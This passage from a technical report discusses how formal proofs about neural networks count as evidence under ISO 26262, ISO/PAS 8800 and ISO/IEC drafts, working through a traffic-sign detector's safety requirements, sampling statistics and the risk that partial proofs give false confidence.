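Salay and Czarnecki interpret unintended functionality broadly enough to include passing a test for the wrong reason, and they propose a new requirement to analyse why each test passed or failed. For example, a detector might recognise people at bus stops by the shelter. A robustness proof around such an image would succeed, because every image in the ball still shows the shelter. A more useful property would let only the background pixels vary, over their whole range, and require the network to keep reporting the person. Verification tools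 would probably struggle to prove this property because so many pixels vary so widely, but a search for counterexamples could expose the mistake.

### The strongest partial specification

Salay and Czarnecki give partial proofs a formal place in Part 6. They rewrite its rule on software safety requirements so that the requirements for a learned component have two parts:

- the strongest partial specification that developers can define for each safety requirement
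- a specification of the data for training, validation and testing

To compensate for accepting an incomplete specification, Salay and Czarnecki require that the two parts together adequately cover the inputs that the component may receive. The data should also contain more examples of dangerous situations, so that the error rate is lowest where errors do most harm. Formal verification remains on the list of methods and is used to prove that the trained model satisfies the partial specification.

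A good argument for giving credit to partial proofs is that requirements-based tests also reach only as far as the requirements, and nobody considers those tests worthless for a network. A supplier who has specified everything that can be specified, and proved it, has taken formal verification as far as it can go. If assessors gave no credit for this, suppliers would have less reason to write partial specifications.

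Salay and Czarnecki define the "strongest" specification as the one that leaves as little as possible for machine learning to determine. This is difficult to review. A reviewer of SPARK contracts looks for missing cases, but whether anyone could have written a stronger partial specification has no definite answer. The supplier also benefits from a weak specification, because it is easier to prove. A simple safeguard is to check whether a trivial network, such as one that never reports a pedestrian, satisfies every property. If it does, the proofs do not address the main hazard.

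They also describe an arrangement that makes some proofs unnecessary. A conventional program applies the partial specification first and passes the network only the inputs it cannot decide, so the specification holds by construction wherever it determines the answer. For pedestrians, though, the program would still need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Their proposal covers networks that form one component of a designed system. It excludes networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands, such as those for which Ghalan and colleagues proved invariance to fog and low sun.

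### A stop sign in 95% of frames

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the safety requirements for a network that detects traffic signs. BSI, the British standards body, published the example. Analysts first decide how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. They convert this into a probability of missing a single sign, and take into account that the car sees each sign in many frames. The resulting requirements are:

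- The network detects stop signs on the car's path, in the correct place, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
- If there is no stop sign, the network does not report one, with a probability above 99% per frame.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

A verifier cannot prove the 95% requirement, because it proves properties that hold for every input in a set. The requirement concerns a share of frames, which depends on how often each image occurs on the road. The verifier can still prove properties of single frames, and engineers can count the frames for which it succeeds.

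Suppose engineers draw 3,000 independent frames from the conditions in which the car will drive. In 97% of them, the network is correct and a verifier proves its answer robust. The standard error is √(0.97 × 0.03 / 3,000), or 0.0031, so the lower limit at 95% confidence is 0.97 − 1.645 × 0.0031, or about 96.5%. The sample therefore supports the claim that the network meets the requirement. That claim is still statistical despite the 2,910 proofs, because they do not cover the frames the car will encounter next.

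For frames like those in the sample, the proofs are unnecessary, because counting the correct frames estimates the required share directly and requiring a proof as well can only lower the count. Proofs become useful when they cover conditions the sample lacks. Hawkins lists rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it as features that vary on the road. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations, so 3,000 frames provide fewer than two for each. If a verifier proved for each frame that the network's answer stays the same at every strength of fog, engineers would no longer have to sample the four fog levels. That would leave 432 combinations with about seven frames each. This works only if the modelled fog resembles real fog.

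Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If the 3,000 frames show 100 stop signs, with 30 frames each, the frames of one sign share the same light, dirt and background. In the worst case, the network gets all 30 frames of a sign right or all 30 wrong. The sample is then equivalent to 100 independent observations with three failures, and the lower limit on the success rate drops to 92.4%, below the requirement. To meet the requirement with an observed success rate of 97%, the frames must carry as much information as somewhat more than 300 independent frames.

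The 95% is also an average over all signs. A network that misses one or two of the 30 frames of each sign is harmless, because the rest of the system still receives at least 28 detections of that sign. A network that misses five signs in every 100 completely and detects the others in every frame has the same average, but the car may drive past those five without stopping. Engineers therefore also need a requirement for each individual sign, such as detection in at least 20 of its 30 frames.

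Hawkins translates all three requirements into a single one, that the network reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This measure combines the share of signs found, the share of false reports and the overlap of the boxes. A network that finds 90% of the signs perfectly, misses the other 10% and never reports a false one scores 0.90, yet fails the 95% requirement. Hawkins notes, though, that developers have to justify the threshold.

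The overlap between boxes (IoU) is also a poor substitute for a position in metres. A sign 0.75 metres wide and 80 metres away appears 9.4 pixels wide at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. If the network's box is one pixel wider and taller than the true box, the IoU is still 0.82, but the distance calculated from the box's width is 72 metres. A proof about IoU therefore cannot establish the limit of 1.2 metres unless the car measures distance another way, for example with lidar.

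Formal verification plays a small part in the example. Hawkins uses the tool DeepCert, which provides "test and formal verification evidence", and finds that the network keeps the required average precision up to a haze strength of 0.5. Hawkins does not separate the two kinds of evidence, but the result looks like a test, because average precision is measured by running a network on a data set. The paper that introduced DeepCert also dealt with classifiers, while the network here is a version of the YOLO detector, and formal verification does not yet work for detectors of realistic size.

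### Supporting evidence and false confidence

Standards bodies mostly treat formal methods as an addition to other evidence. In the introduction to its standard on neural network robustness, ISO/IEC (2023) notes that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but that proving it requires formal analysis. It calls formal methods complementary to other methods. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft specification 42119-3, groups formal methods with simulation and evaluation, and likewise describes them as complementing testing.

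This position fits Part 6, which lets developers combine methods, and it does not require any one proof to establish safety alone. Its weakness is that "supporting evidence" can mean almost nothing. If the supplier would release the same network after the same tests without the proof, the proof has not supported anything. The safety argument should therefore state what depends on the proof, such as a smaller number of fog recordings or a larger permitted sensor error. Calling proofs supporting evidence also undervalues them for simple networks. A proof that a network's output stays within a band around a braking formula covers every speed and distance, which tests cannot do.

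Partial proofs could mislead an assessor, who might read "formally verified" and assume much more than anyone has proved. Khlaaf and Ryan's doubts about camera perception, the hidden backdoors of Szász and colleagues, and the digit classifiers of Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, which are too insensitive to changes in their input, show how this could happen, although none of this work is about ISO 26262.

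A step in the ISO/IEC draft could mislead in this way. If a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, the draft recommends strengthening the precondition, the postcondition or both until the solver reaches a decision. Strengthening a precondition shrinks the input set. Suppose a braking requirement covers distances from 5 to 50 metres, and the solver succeeds only after an engineer raises the lower limit to 30. The proof is valid, but it no longer covers the distances at which braking is most urgent. Under ISO 26262, the developers would have to check the changed property against the original requirement and find another way to cover the excluded distances.

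Training a network to be easy to prove can also make the car less safe, because it reduces accuracy. Proofs, like high test accuracy, can give false confidence, which is a reason to report proofs precisely. "The steering changes by at most 0.84 degrees for this fog model at these 133 points" is much harder to misread than "the network is robust to fog". The proof does harm if an assessor would accept fewer tests because of the second statement.

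### An assurance argument in place of the recommendation

Another view is that Part 6 of ISO 26262 is the wrong basis for judging these proofs. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, as no longer sufficient for the risks of AI. It presents the newer ISO/PAS 8800 as filling the gap.

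ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in series-production vehicles, including uses outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish with less formal agreement than an International Standard. ISO explains that the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on the process or the product. Developers instead write an assurance argument for each project, with the reasons and evidence for considering its AI elements safe.

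An assurance argument suits partial proofs better than the list of methods in Part 6. The argument starts from a claim, such as "a sensor error of 1 metre cannot reduce braking by more than 0.2 metres per second squared", and the developer then looks for the best evidence for that claim, which may be a proof. A developer who starts from the list may instead look for something to prove because formal verification is on it. If no proof would support any claim in the argument, the developer can leave formal verification out without having to justify omitting a listed method.

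ISO/PAS 8800 does not replace ISO 26262 Part 6, though. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes it as complementary to ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* places the AI system and its models under ISO/PAS 8800 and keeps the rest of the vehicle function under ISO 26262. ISO notes that ISO 26262 is enough on its own for some AI technology. This would make sense for a small network with a complete specification, such as one that reproduces a table.

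The purposes also stay nearly the same. Under the requirements that Hawkins reproduces, developers must verify that the AI system meets its safety requirements and have confidence that it has no unintended functionality. They derive test cases with the methods in Part 6. The same questions therefore apply to a partial proof under either document.

One of the requirements suits partial proofs particularly well. Developers must identify any safety requirement that the AI system meets for only part of its input space, and report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system. A verifier's result often has this form. For example, the proof for the cruise-control network left out a region that emergency braking could cover. For a camera network, developers can report which images the verifier has covered, but nobody can describe the remaining images well enough to assign them to another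 function.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. It argues that no such targets exist for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves under limited conditions and ask a person to take over when those conditions end. The 95% in the stop-sign example is such a target, taken from an analysis of the whole vehicle, and proofs about the network cannot correct it if it is wrong. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for large language models in vehicles, partly because the document covers value alignment in only a few short sections.

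The verification and validation clause of ISO/PAS 8800 has sections on component testing, integration, virtual and physical tests, and performance and safety validation, but none named after formal verification. Two of the standard's annexes may matter more to developers who want to use proofs. One analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and the other covers how to identify software units in systems based on neural networks. Part 6 of ISO 26262 applies formal verification to units, so it matters whether a unit is a whole network or a group of layers. If a group of layers can be a unit, the proof by Cheng, Huang and colleagues about the last layers of Audi's network would be unit verification.

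### Standards in preparation

ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, according to its catalogue. It first planned a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, as another publicly available specification, but abandoned that project on 16 March 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. The responsible ISO working group had also begun two technical reports in June, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

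Members voted on the ISO/IEC draft on verification between July and September 2025, and ISO/IEC sent it back to the committee in October. On 6 February 2026, ISO/IEC registered a second draft, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 3*, for formal approval, which is still its listed stage.

The 2025 draft covers formal methods in more detail than ISO/PAS 8800 appears to. It explains bound propagation (under the name abstract interpretation), exact solvers and model checking, and notes that ISO 26262 recommends formal methods for certain safety-critical systems. Its example of a property is that a picture of a dog keeps its label when slightly lightened or darkened. But it is written for every industry and does not state how much a proved property counts towards a particular ASIL.

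Part 2 of the new ISO series may not settle this either. ISO describes Part 2's requirements as independent of the type of AI and the application, and leaves details for specific methods such as machine learning to later parts. Any rule about how much a proof counts as evidence for a neural network in a car would belong in one of those later parts.
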